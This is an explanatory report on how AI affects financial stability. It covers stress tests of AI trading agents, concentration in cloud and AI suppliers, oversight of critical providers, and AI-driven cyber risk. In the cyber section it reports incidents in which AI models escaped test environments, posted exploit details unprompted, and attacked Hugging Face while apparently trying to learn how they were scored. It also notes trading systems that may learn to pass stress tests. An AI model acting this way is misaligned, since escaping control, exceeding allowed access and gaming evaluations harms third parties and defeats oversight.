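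The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), run with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, is closest to Adrian's request for tests that capture how AI systems interact. According to the BIS, it will compare language-model agents with agents that follow simple rules, look for what makes their behaviour correlated, and examine whether they amplify stress. The comparison matters because simple rules caused the crashes of 1987 and 2010, so a simulated crash among AI agents would prove little about AI if rule-following agents caused crashes just as often. The project will also explore ways to influence the agents' behaviour. Breeden suggests, for example, studying how their objectives could take account of public policy goals.

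Outside Britain, the one national exercise with firms that Adrian mentions is Japan's work with major institutions, which concerns cyberattacks.

### Opaque models and known tests

Even a good stress test would reveal less about an AI model than about a simple program. Inspectors can't read a selling rule in a large neural network, as they could have in the 2010 program, so they learn only how it responded to the situations in the test. Small changes to a test can also alter the result. In the Federal Reserve experiments, just swapping the colours that stood for good and bad news changed how the models traded. A supervisor would have to run each scenario with many different wordings, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier updated the model.

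In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) sees a deeper problem, which he calls asymmetric understanding. AI agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may have no concepts for interpreting the agents' decisions. If so, more disclosure would help supervisors less than Adrian hopes, because a firm can disclose everything it knows about a model and still not know why the model sells. Brunnermeier would keep some markets separate so that people could fall back on them.

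Firms may also design their systems to pass the test. If a stress test always assumes that shares fall 30% while government bonds rise, rewarding a system for both high returns and passing the test favours positions that lose money only when shares and bonds fall together, as they did in 2022. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending or noticing it. The speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) raised the more troubling possibility that trading systems could learn to profit from making a shock worse.

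One defence is to keep the test secret. For years the Federal Reserve withheld important details of the models behind its bank stress tests, partly out of concern that banks would adopt the same models and make the same mistakes. But secrecy makes it hard for banks to challenge a bad result, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models. Brunnermeier favours simpler central bank rules and less deliberate ambiguity because he thinks people will struggle to keep up with AI agents. An authority could follow his advice and still keep its tests unpredictable by publishing its standards in advance and choosing the scenarios at random.

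An inventory as detailed as the one above would also be a heavy burden for a small broker that uses AI to draft emails. Some authorities in the FSB survey recommended asking firms only a few high-value questions, and one credited its very high response rate to a simple questionnaire. Supervisors could limit the inventory to firms whose systems trade large amounts without approval, which are still few.

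### Connecting the authorities' AI to the firms' AI

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that authorities can keep up with periodic surveys and tests. They propose that authorities build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private firms and other authorities, through interfaces that let the systems query each other.

Suppose the authority's system queries every fund's system about what the fund would do if a large hedge fund failed. The responses add up to $3 billion of planned bond sales, but buyers can absorb only $2 billion, so the authority's system calculates a lower price and repeats the query. At that price more funds face margin calls, and planned sales rise to $12 billion. The Bank of England's system-wide exercises work in a similar way but take more than a year. Connected systems could repeat the calculation every day, and the authority could also test whether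 an emergency loan or a trading halt would stop the selling.

The most serious objection is that a system's answers to hypothetical questions may not match how it trades, either because the firm wants to look safe or because real markets differ from the description. An authority could compare earlier answers with actual trades after each real shock, but this check would come too late for the largest shocks.

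The questions could also give information away. If the authority's system suddenly sent questions about a failure in the French bond market, the funds' systems might infer that officials were worried and start selling. Asking about many markets every day would make any one question less revealing.

Firms would worry about exposing their trading strategies, and attackers would have a strong reason to target an interface connected to so many firms. The authority could also face a legal problem if it saw that a firm's system planned to sell heavily and did nothing, because the firm could later argue that the authority had accepted the plan. If the authority bought its AI from the same supplier as the firms, its system might miss the same dangers.

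Danielsson and Uthemann answer that authorities without such systems will understand less and less of what the private sector does. That is a good reason to build expertise, but authorities could test the idea without a permanent connection. A supervisor could send the largest AI traders the same few dozen hypothetical scenarios each quarter, require them to run the systems they actually trade with, and collect only the resulting orders. The supervisor could then see which firms would sell together, without the firms having to hand over their models.

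## What happens if many banks rely on the same AI or cloud provider?

Trading systems built on the same model might all sell at once, but an outage at a shared supplier can also disrupt the firms that rely on it. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted Lloyds Bank and Halifax in Britain, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the broker Robinhood and the payment app Venmo, according to TechInformed's *Major AWS outage in US-EAST-1 disrupts Canva, Lloyds Bank, Coinbase*. The fault was in ordinary cloud software, but much of the AI that banks use runs on the same clouds.

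### The layers beneath a bank's AI

Suppose a bank buys a tool that drafts replies to customers' complaints. The software vendor probably uses another company's language model and pays for each request. The model's developer runs it on a cloud company's servers, which contain chips made for AI. The tool may also use data from yet another company. The bank has a contract only with the vendor and may not know who the others are.

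| Layer | Examples | Share of the three largest suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | No figure for financial firms, but Nvidia alone sells most AI chips |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 73% |
| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 44% |
| Data | Bloomberg, London Stock Exchange Group | 33% |
| Software vendor | BlackRock, which sells an investment platform called Aladdin | No comparable figure |

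The percentages come from the Bank of England's 2024 survey of British financial firms. They are the top three suppliers' share of all the times firms named a supplier, so a company that provides one trivial tool counts as much as one that keeps a bank's payments running. The figures also predate much of the recent growth in generative AI. In the same survey, a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022.

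Each layer a tool depends on adds another way for it to fail. Suppose the cloud, model, data and software services each work 99.9% of the time, so each is down for about nine hours a year. If they fail independently, a tool that needs all four is down for about 35 hours a year.

The layers overlap. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud and develops its own models. Banks can buy Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud or Google's, so a bank that uses models from two developers may still depend on one cloud company.

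### A small risk for each bank

A dependence that is harmless for one bank can be dangerous for the financial system when many banks share it. Suppose 20 banks each use a different provider, and every provider fails on one day in 1,000. Two or more banks will be down on the same day only about once in 15 years. If all 20 use the same provider, each bank is down as often as before, but all 20 go down together, about once in three years.

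No single bank has a reason to avoid a provider that other banks use, because its own risk of an outage is the same either way. But when a shared provider fails, customers can't switch to a card from another bank that relies on it. Banks also count on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so an outage can leave healthy banks short of cash. In November 1985 a software fault at just one bank, the Bank of New York, stopped it from sending out government bonds and collecting the money for them. It had to borrow more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve, whose own systems were still working.

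Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the providers' market shares. If three AI providers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of banks, the index is:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

The maximum is 10,000, when everyone uses one provider. Now suppose the first two providers run on the same cloud. If that cloud fails, 80% of banks lose their AI at once, so the two should count as one:

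80² + 20² = 6,400 + 400 = 6,800

Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two banks picked at random depend on the same supplier. That chance rises from 38% to 68%, although no bank has changed its provider. A supervisor who knew only the banks' direct contracts would calculate 38%. Neither figure measures how much damage an outage would do, because that depends on what the banks use the AI for.

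### How the Amazon outage spread

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explained the October 2025 failure in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many AWS services store data in a database called DynamoDB, which they find by looking up its address in a directory that automated programs keep current. AWS ran three copies of the updating program in separate locations for safety. One copy had fallen behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted the old set that had just been put in use. At 7:48 a.m. London time, the directory was left with no address for DynamoDB in Virginia, and the automated programs couldn't restore it.

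Engineers restored the address by hand in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted almost 12 more hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all, the attempts timed out, and each timeout added to a queue of work. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited new requests and restarted machines until the queue cleared. A backlog of network settings then made working machines fail automatic health checks, which took them out of service. Most services were back to normal by 10:20 p.m. London time.

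Servers that were already running kept running, but customers could not reliably start new ones for much of the day, so a firm whose backup plan was to start spare servers in Virginia could not have relied on it. Firms that already kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, although the copies lagged behind.

The three copies of the updating program did not protect AWS, because they all controlled the same record. The failure also affected some customers far from Virginia. For about an hour and a half, users of an AWS data-analysis service in every region of the world could not run queries with one common type of login, because a defect made the software check those logins in Virginia. Customers also couldn't open support cases with AWS for nearly three hours.

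The outage inconvenienced bank customers but did not become a financial crisis. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the EU's first annual report on incidents at financial firms (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Most failures had other causes, but one supplier's failure can affect many firms.

### Who oversees the providers

Supervisors have long told banks to manage the risks from their own suppliers. The EU and Britain have added direct oversight of the suppliers that matter most. Adrian was referring to these two regimes when he said that authorities have extended their resilience rules to AI and cloud vendors.

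| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for firms since January 2025 | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 |
| Who chooses the providers | The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice |
| Providers chosen by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |

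Under DORA, the three EU authorities look at how important a provider is to the financial system, whether firms use it for essential activities, and how easily they could replace it. The 19 providers include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services. One of the authorities leads the oversight of each provider and can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes.

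The EU overseer can fine a provider that doesn't cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day, for up to six months. For a company with annual revenue of $100 billion, that is about $2.7 million a day and $500 million in total. The overseer's recommendations are not binding. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using a provider that ignores them, but an order to leave a major cloud would cause much of the disruption the law is meant to prevent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts that the EU has much control over American cloud companies, even though some of their European subsidiaries are on the list.

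In Britain, the Bank of England, its supervisory arm the Prudential Regulation Authority, and the FCA jointly oversee providers that the Treasury designates as critical third parties. The regulators can gather information, and make and enforce rules for these providers. The first four providers designated, from 13 July 2026, were Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 supply payment and other financial technology. The Treasury expects the total to stay small.

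Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. That may change in the EU, where officials said on 2 December that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that AI companies had expressed interest in joining but there was no timetable. In Britain, the Treasury Committee had asked for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026, as Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* notes, and the Treasury has acted on the request for cloud providers.

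British regulators can oversee some AI through cloud providers, because Google and Microsoft sell AI models as part of their cloud businesses. But this oversight applies only to services that matter to the whole financial sector, so a designated company's AI models are not automatically covered.

Britain took years to begin overseeing cloud providers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk from them since 2018 and concluded in 2021 that it could grow without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). The first designations of providers for such oversight came five years later. If oversight of AI developers took as long, banks would be using models several generations newer by the time it began.

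### Mapping the dependencies

Adrian's first request is for a map of AI dependencies across the whole financial system. The EU already has a starting point because its financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. The authorities used these registers to choose the 19 providers they designated as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). British firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027.

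A supervisor can calculate the 3,800 in the earlier example from a list of contracts, but calculating the 6,800 also requires knowing which model each vendor's product uses and which cloud that model runs on. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025), suggests that authorities could examine vendors' suppliers through the subcontracting procedures of companies designated as critical. That wouldn't help with a small vendor that isn't designated and changes its model without telling the bank.

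The map would also have to record how long each bank could manage without the service, because losing a model that five banks use to release payments would be a bigger problem than losing one that a hundred banks use to summarise meetings.

### Minimum standards

Britain's designated providers must follow six fundamental rules, run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. Google Cloud had been under this regime for three months when its London outage hit banks on 20 October 2026, which is too short a time to judge the regime. No standard will prevent every failure, and one that halved the number of outages would still leave just as many banks exposed to each outage.

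Standards written for cloud services also miss some ways AI can fail. A developer may withdraw an old version of a model, or change it so that it answers differently, even though every server is working. A bank that has tested a fraud tool on one version would then have to test it again. Standards might therefore require AI developers to give a minimum period of notice before withdrawing a version and to report changes in a model's behaviour, as well as to meet the usual targets for restoring service.

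### When every bank has the same backup plan

The London outage shows why Adrian also asks for plans that cover many firms at once. King (2026), in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, reported problems for customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut. Power had failed in one zone, or group of data centres, in Google's London region. The German trade site speicherguide.de, in *Google Cloud* (2026), explains that a control system misread a voltage signal, so the backup generators did not start. The incident lasted seven hours and 52 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026), and Revolut listed 27 services as partly unavailable, in places as far away as Singapore.

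During the outage, Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) advised affected customers to move their work to another zone or region if they could. This was sensible for any one customer, but speicherguide.de reports that the fallback zones became overloaded, which prolonged the disruption.

AI providers could run into the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the three providers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% each keep spare capacity equal to 10% of their normal load. If the largest fails, the other two can take on 3% + 2%, or 5% of the market's total demand, which is only one in ten of the failed provider's requests. Every bank may plan to switch to another provider, and a supervisor who read the plans one by one would approve them all, even though the remaining providers couldn't take all the banks at once.

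A joint plan would decide in advance which work gets spare capacity first, for example payments and fraud checks before marketing. The AI providers would have to agree to it, and probably their customers outside finance too, since hospitals and power companies would want the same capacity. Banks could also pay to reserve capacity, but idle AI chips are expensive.

### What a bank can do when its model fails

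The FSB has proposed that firms manage concentration risk and plan for business continuity when they buy AI from outside providers. A bank has three main ways to keep operating if a provider fails.

If its AI provider has an outage, a bank can switch to another model. This is quick if the bank has already signed the contract, passed the security checks and built software that can send requests to either provider. Making sure the second model does the job properly is harder, because instructions written for one model may work poorly with another. A bank that has never run its fraud checks on the backup model would be testing it on real customers during an outage. The backup also needs to run on a different cloud. Different models made similar mistakes in experiments, but that matters less here because the bank needs a model that is still working.

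A bank can run a smaller AI model on its own computers, where it will keep working if an outside provider goes down. Developers publish some models for anyone to download. A smaller model may be good enough to sort emails or flag odd transactions, but not to run a complicated task with many steps. The bank must also buy hardware and employ people to maintain it, which is realistic for a large bank but much less so for a small one.

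The bank can instead go back to manual work if it still has enough staff. Suppose a bank's systems flag 10,000 suspicious payments a day. AI clears 9,000, and 50 employees check the other 1,000, at 20 each. Without the AI, the bank would need 500 employees to check them all. With only 50, it must delay most of the flagged payments or let them through unchecked. People also get worse at work they no longer do, so a bank that relies on this fallback has to practise it.

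For many uses of AI, such as drafting documents, a bank can wait out an outage. Because few AI agents now act alone, the failure of a model developer would probably do much less harm than the failure of a major cloud provider. That would change if banks gave agents control of payments or cash management and then cut the teams that used to do the work.

### Should supervisors favour known suppliers?

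Adrian's warning against favouring a few approved providers applies to designation as well as minimum standards. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation, but customers may still treat it as a seal of quality. That might be one reason AI companies are interested in joining the EU regime.

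There is still a good case for using well-known suppliers. A large cloud company can spend far more on backup systems and security than a small one. Supervisors have few specialists, so they can examine nine companies much more closely than 90. A bank that moved to an obscure provider to diversify might also have more outages.

Suppose 20 banks can either share one large provider that is down for five hours a year or each use a different small provider that is down for 20 hours a year. The banks would lose 100 hours of service in total with the large provider and 400 with the small ones, though the small providers would rarely fail at the same time. The large provider is the better choice unless an hour of downtime does more than four times as much damage per bank when all 20 banks are down as when only one is.

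For drafting emails, a shared outage is hardly worse per bank than a separate one, so the banks may as well all use the most reliable provider. For payments, a shared outage could easily be more than four times worse, because customers have no other bank to turn to and banks are waiting for money from each other. This suggests that supervisors should limit their concern about concentration to the few functions where simultaneous failure is the main danger.

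Supervisors can also require a result without favouring any supplier. British banks must already decide how long each important service can be down before it causes intolerable harm, and show that they can stay within that limit. One bank could meet this rule with a large provider and a well-rehearsed manual process, and another with two small providers on different clouds. If all the banks chose the same large provider and the same backup, each would still pass, so the supervisor would need the map to notice the shared dependence.

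## How does AI change the cyber risk to the financial system?

An attacker can time an attack to coincide with a crisis, whereas an outage at a shared supplier is usually an accident and would coincide with one only by chance. In the IMF's fullest analysis of this threat, a June 2026 note, Adrian and colleagues argue that the main danger is AI making familiar attacks faster, more frequent and broader, rather than creating new kinds of attack. Because banks share so much software and so many suppliers, one weakness can expose many of them at once.

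Suppose 20 banks use a program with the same flaw, and attackers need two weeks of skilled work to break into each bank. After the first break-in, the other banks have at least two weeks to install the software maker's fix. If AI lets the attackers try all 20 on the same day, the other banks won't be warned in time to install it.

### The figures behind the warning

The table combines the note's main figures with data from *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a BIS bulletin published a month later.

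| Measure | Earlier | Later | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time attackers took to spread beyond the first machine | 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes (2025) | CrowdStrike, a security company |
| Critical software flaws reported per day | 10 (2022–25) | Almost 20 (April–May 2026) | US National Vulnerability Database |
| Best AI score on a test of attacking the Firefox browser | 15.2% (previous best model) | 84% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |

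The drop from 48 to 29 minutes is a 40% reduction, not the 65% stated in the IMF note. The 65% figure is the increase in attackers' speed.

CrowdStrike also reported that activity by attackers who use AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. The company sells protection against such attacks, and the figure doesn't measure how much AI helped the attackers. In the vast majority of the attacks it detected, intruders used no malicious software and moved through access routes the victims trusted. Fixing software flaws faster would not have stopped many of those attacks.

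Attackers also start using new flaws sooner. The website Zero Day Clock shows that the average delay between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use has shrunk sharply since 2018. In a growing share of cases, attackers use the flaw on or before the day it becomes public.

A rise in reported security flaws can be good news if defenders are finding them. More than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and finds that attackers still use only about 1.4% of the flaws. But at that rate, doubling the total also doubles the number attackers use, from about 700 to 1,400.

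### What Mythos changed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws without human help. In Anthropic's tests, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In another test, the model escaped its restricted environment. It then posted details of an exploit to public websites, which nobody had told it to do.

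Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically for this. The abilities came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers could expect their models to acquire them too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acquired them within weeks. On expert-level tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. The IMF note gives 73% for Mythos, a figure from an earlier institute report that probably used different tasks or settings.

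Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, but the simulated network had no staff defending it. Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises the country's banks and markets, pointed out this limit in *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026), citing the institute's view that nobody had yet established whether such models could successfully attack well-defended systems.

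Attacks have also become cheap to attempt. The BIS economists estimate that the computing for a full attempt costs $5,000–10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth of that with several other leading models, and as little as $50–100 with the cheapest. These are prices per attempt, and even the best models completed the simulation only some of the time. A low price doesn't help an attacker if the model never succeeds, but an attacker who can afford thousands of attempts needs only a few to work.

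Keeping a model private delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that models anyone can download trail the best ones by six to seven months in cyber abilities. If that gap held, a downloadable model with the cyber abilities Mythos had in April would appear by about November.

### How a missed payment becomes a financial problem

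The IMF warned in May that severe cyber incidents could cause funding pressures and raise doubts about banks' solvency, as Profit's *IMF warns AI-powered cyberattacks could threaten global financial stability* (2026) reported. Attackers can cause these problems without stealing anything.

Suppose Bank A starts the day with $3 billion in its account at the central bank. It expects to receive $10 billion and has to pay out $11 billion. Then an attack disables Bank B, which was due to send $4 billion of the $10 billion. Bank A now has only $9 billion to cover $11 billion of payments, so it is $2 billion short. It has not made a loss, because Bank B still owes it the $4 billion.

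Nine other banks have $1 billion each to spare, so on an ordinary day Bank A could easily borrow what it needs. But these banks don't know how long Bank B will be down, whether its records are intact, or who else it has failed to pay. If each keeps an extra $800 million in case the payments it expects don't arrive, only $1.8 billion is left to lend. Bank A then misses $200 million of payments, and the banks waiting for that money may miss theirs.

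If Bank B can still receive payments but can't send any, it also drains cash from everyone else. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York modelled this with US payment data. They estimated that an attack on any of the five most active banks would affect 38% of the payment network on average. If other banks responded by hoarding cash, the payments that failed to go through could exceed 2.5 times daily GDP.

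Doubts about solvency make the shortage worse. From outside, a sound bank with broken computers looks much like a bank that has run out of money. Lenders who can't tell the difference may refuse to renew the sound bank's loans, and it may then have to sell assets at a loss.

Part of this sequence already happened in November 2023, when a cyberattack disrupted the US brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The unit settled trades in US government bonds. Press reports said it temporarily owed BNY Mellon $9 billion, many times its own capital, and ICBC had to inject money. There was no sign that AI played a part. The damage stayed limited because ICBC could pay and other firms believed it could.

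### The same attack on a different day

In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) argues that the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the attack. An attack on a calm day is a costly operational problem, but the same attack would have made a crisis worse on 1 October 2008, two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, or on 16 March 2020, during the scramble for cash at the start of the pandemic. He calls an attack that coincides with a crisis a double coincidence.

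In a crisis, the officials and bank executives who would handle a cyberattack are already in emergency meetings about funding. Lenders are more likely to take a late payment as a sign of insolvency. An attack on the payment system could also stop a central bank's emergency loans from reaching the banks that need them.

A serious attack would rarely coincide with severe market stress by chance. Suppose a year has 250 working days, markets are under severe stress on five of them, and a serious attack happens every two years. If the timing is random, an attack falls on one of those five days about once a century. If AI makes serious attacks ten times as frequent, that happens about once a decade. This is one reason more attacks could threaten financial stability even if none is more powerful than before.

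Attackers can time an attack to coincide with a crisis because signs of stress, such as rising borrowing costs for banks, are public. Danielsson thinks governments are the most likely to wait for a crisis, and that they could also create the stress themselves by spreading a false report that a bank is failing. A convincing fake video could start a run before the bank has time to deny it. False reports have moved markets before. In 1814, a man in uniform brought false news of Napoleon's death to Dover, and market prices in London rose until people discovered the hoax.

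There are reasons to doubt that many attackers would wait for a crisis. Criminals who want money gain little by delaying, and the flaw they plan to use may be fixed in the meantime. A government whose own banks depend on the dollar system would risk hurting itself. Danielsson says that firms contain most attacks, and he describes what could happen without estimating how likely it is. But he makes a good case against relying on past success, because a supervisor who has seen banks handle ten attacks in calm markets has learned little about how they would handle one in a crisis.

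### Three incidents from July to December 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published its findings in August alongside reports from two independent research firms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of these reports, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a multi-day attack by about 700 agents, which coordinated on an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

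The incident shows that AI agents can attack a real company without a person choosing the target. Agents could therefore attack a bank without anyone intending it, and threats of prison would not deter them. But OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and Hugging Face is not a bank, so the incident doesn't show how easily an outsider could get a public model to do the same, or how well the agents would do against a large bank's defences.

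In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea, in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool belonging to Binance. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that hijacking the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

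If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers stronger, but better evidence that a firm's own AI tools can give attackers another way in. That risk grows as firms give these tools more access. The theft also didn't test whether missed payments lead to hoarding, because Binance doesn't operate the payment systems that connect banks.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not disclose the algorithms or the methods in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was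 valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Weaknesses in cryptography are the clearest case of the breadth that worries Adrian and colleagues. Banks use cryptography to prove who sent a payment and to keep others from changing it. A weakness in a common method can affect products from many software makers at once. Replacing the method means finding every system that uses it, which can take large organisations years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch to the newer standards only in the first half of 2027.

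Yet nobody has shown that criminals can use the weaknesses. The Financial Times reported that the research does not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance (Bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). Bitcoin's price still fell sharply, so such a discovery can move a market before anyone misuses it.

### Are defenders keeping pace?

AI helps defenders much as it helps attackers. It can search a bank's software for flaws, detect unusual activity in an employee's account, sort thousands of alerts and suggest which systems to restore first. After the Mythos announcement, security fixes to Firefox rose sixfold in a month.

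The BIS economists think attackers may still have the advantage, because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every system all the time. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, expects the new models to strengthen cyber resilience eventually. But it raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026).

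Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected companies access to Mythos for defence, began with 12 partners and $100 million in usage credits. VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, though the list may be missing some fixes.

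Banks then have to install the patches. Suppose a bank's software used to need five urgent patches a day and now needs ten, but its staff can test and install only seven. The backlog grows by three a day and reaches 270 in three months. The bank could test each patch less thoroughly, but a faulty patch can stop payments, as an attack can. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, made this point in a letter covered by FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*.

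Access to the best tools has also been unequal. In May, large American banks with early access to Mythos were rushing to fix weaknesses, while euro-area banks had no access, according to Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Frank Elderson, a senior ECB supervisor, told banks that lack of access was no excuse for inaction.

Adrian is more positive about central banks' own defences. He writes in the July post that a BIS survey found most of them were adopting, or planning to adopt, generative AI to detect and respond to threats. *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey, which collected 32 responses in January 2024 from a group of central banks' information security chiefs.

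| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Already using AI | 71% |
| Planning to within one to two years | 26% |
| Had a strategy for adopting AI | 19% |
| Thought AI effective or very effective against cyber threats compared with traditional methods | 44% |
| Saw threat detection as an area where AI could help | 57% |

The 71% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The question was "Are you currently using AI systems in your organisation?", so a central bank that used AI only to forecast inflation could have said yes. Of the respondents, 96% rated the risk of using AI for cyber security at five or more out of ten, and their biggest practical difficulty was finding people who understood both fields. The survey was two and a half years old when Adrian cited it and predated Mythos by more than two years, so it can't show whether central banks are keeping up now.

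### Limiting the damage

Adrian and colleagues advise banks to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what an intruder can reach. If a bank has 1,000 machines on one open network, an intruder who controls one may be able to reach them all. If the bank divides the network into 20 zones of 50 machines and strictly checks all traffic between them, the first break-in exposes 50 machines. The checks are expensive and can block legitimate work, so many banks with old systems have delayed dividing their networks.

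Banks also have to contain attacks quickly. Staff who take an hour to notice an attack will usually be too late if it spreads in 29 minutes. An AI tool could disconnect a suspicious machine within seconds, which is why the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury asked British firms in May to consider automated defences. But a false alarm could disconnect a payment server and itself cause an outage. Adrian wants "clear guardrails" on defensive AI. One sensible rule would let the tool isolate an employee's laptop by itself but require a person to approve shutting down any system that moves money.

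Recovery means getting essential services back even if the attackers have damaged everything. Bailey urged banks to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines. For example, a bank that can rebuild 20 servers an hour would need 25 hours to rebuild all 500 of its servers, but it could have the 40 it needs for payments running in two hours if it had identified them in advance. A bank also needs backup copies that the attackers couldn't reach, and a way to check that the restored account balances are right.

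Firms have too little reason to share what they learn. Suppose it costs a bank $1 million to find a software flaw, and fixing it saves the bank $500,000 in expected losses. The bank won't search for it. If 20 banks use the same software, the total saving is $10 million, so the search is worth paying for. The BIS economists use this sort of gap between individual and total savings to argue for coordinated searches and information-sharing. The IMF note also calls for incident reports in a standard form that identifies the affected services and suppliers, so that a supervisor who receives several reports at once can see whether they have the same cause.

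### Japan's preparations

Japan has put many of these ideas into instructions for banks. On 24 April, less than three weeks after the Mythos announcement, the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange, according to the FSA's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). A working group of 36 organisations followed in May. Okasaka reported for Reuters that the group included the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI and that Mizuho, one of the three banks, chaired it.

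On 22 May Japan's FSA asked financial institutions to carry out nine measures and suggested a timeframe of about a month. It told top executives to take charge themselves, choose which services matter most and protect those first, especially services that customers use over the internet, such as online banking. It also asked banks to move staff from other projects to patching and to check that their suppliers' contracts cover urgent work at night and on holidays. Banks were also to check that a supplier has enough people to patch many banks' systems at once.

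The FSA accepts that banks may have to test patches less thoroughly to install them sooner, and warns executives that this could cause more system failures. If a bank can't patch quickly, it should block suspicious traffic before it reaches the flawed system and make it harder for an intruder to reach other systems.

The most striking measure is for banks to decide in advance when they would shut down an important service to protect it. This is prudent for one bank, but if ten banks discovered the same flaw and all suspended payments on the same afternoon, they could cause the chain of missed payments and hoarding even without an attack. Authorities would need to know the banks' criteria for shutting down and agree which services must continue.

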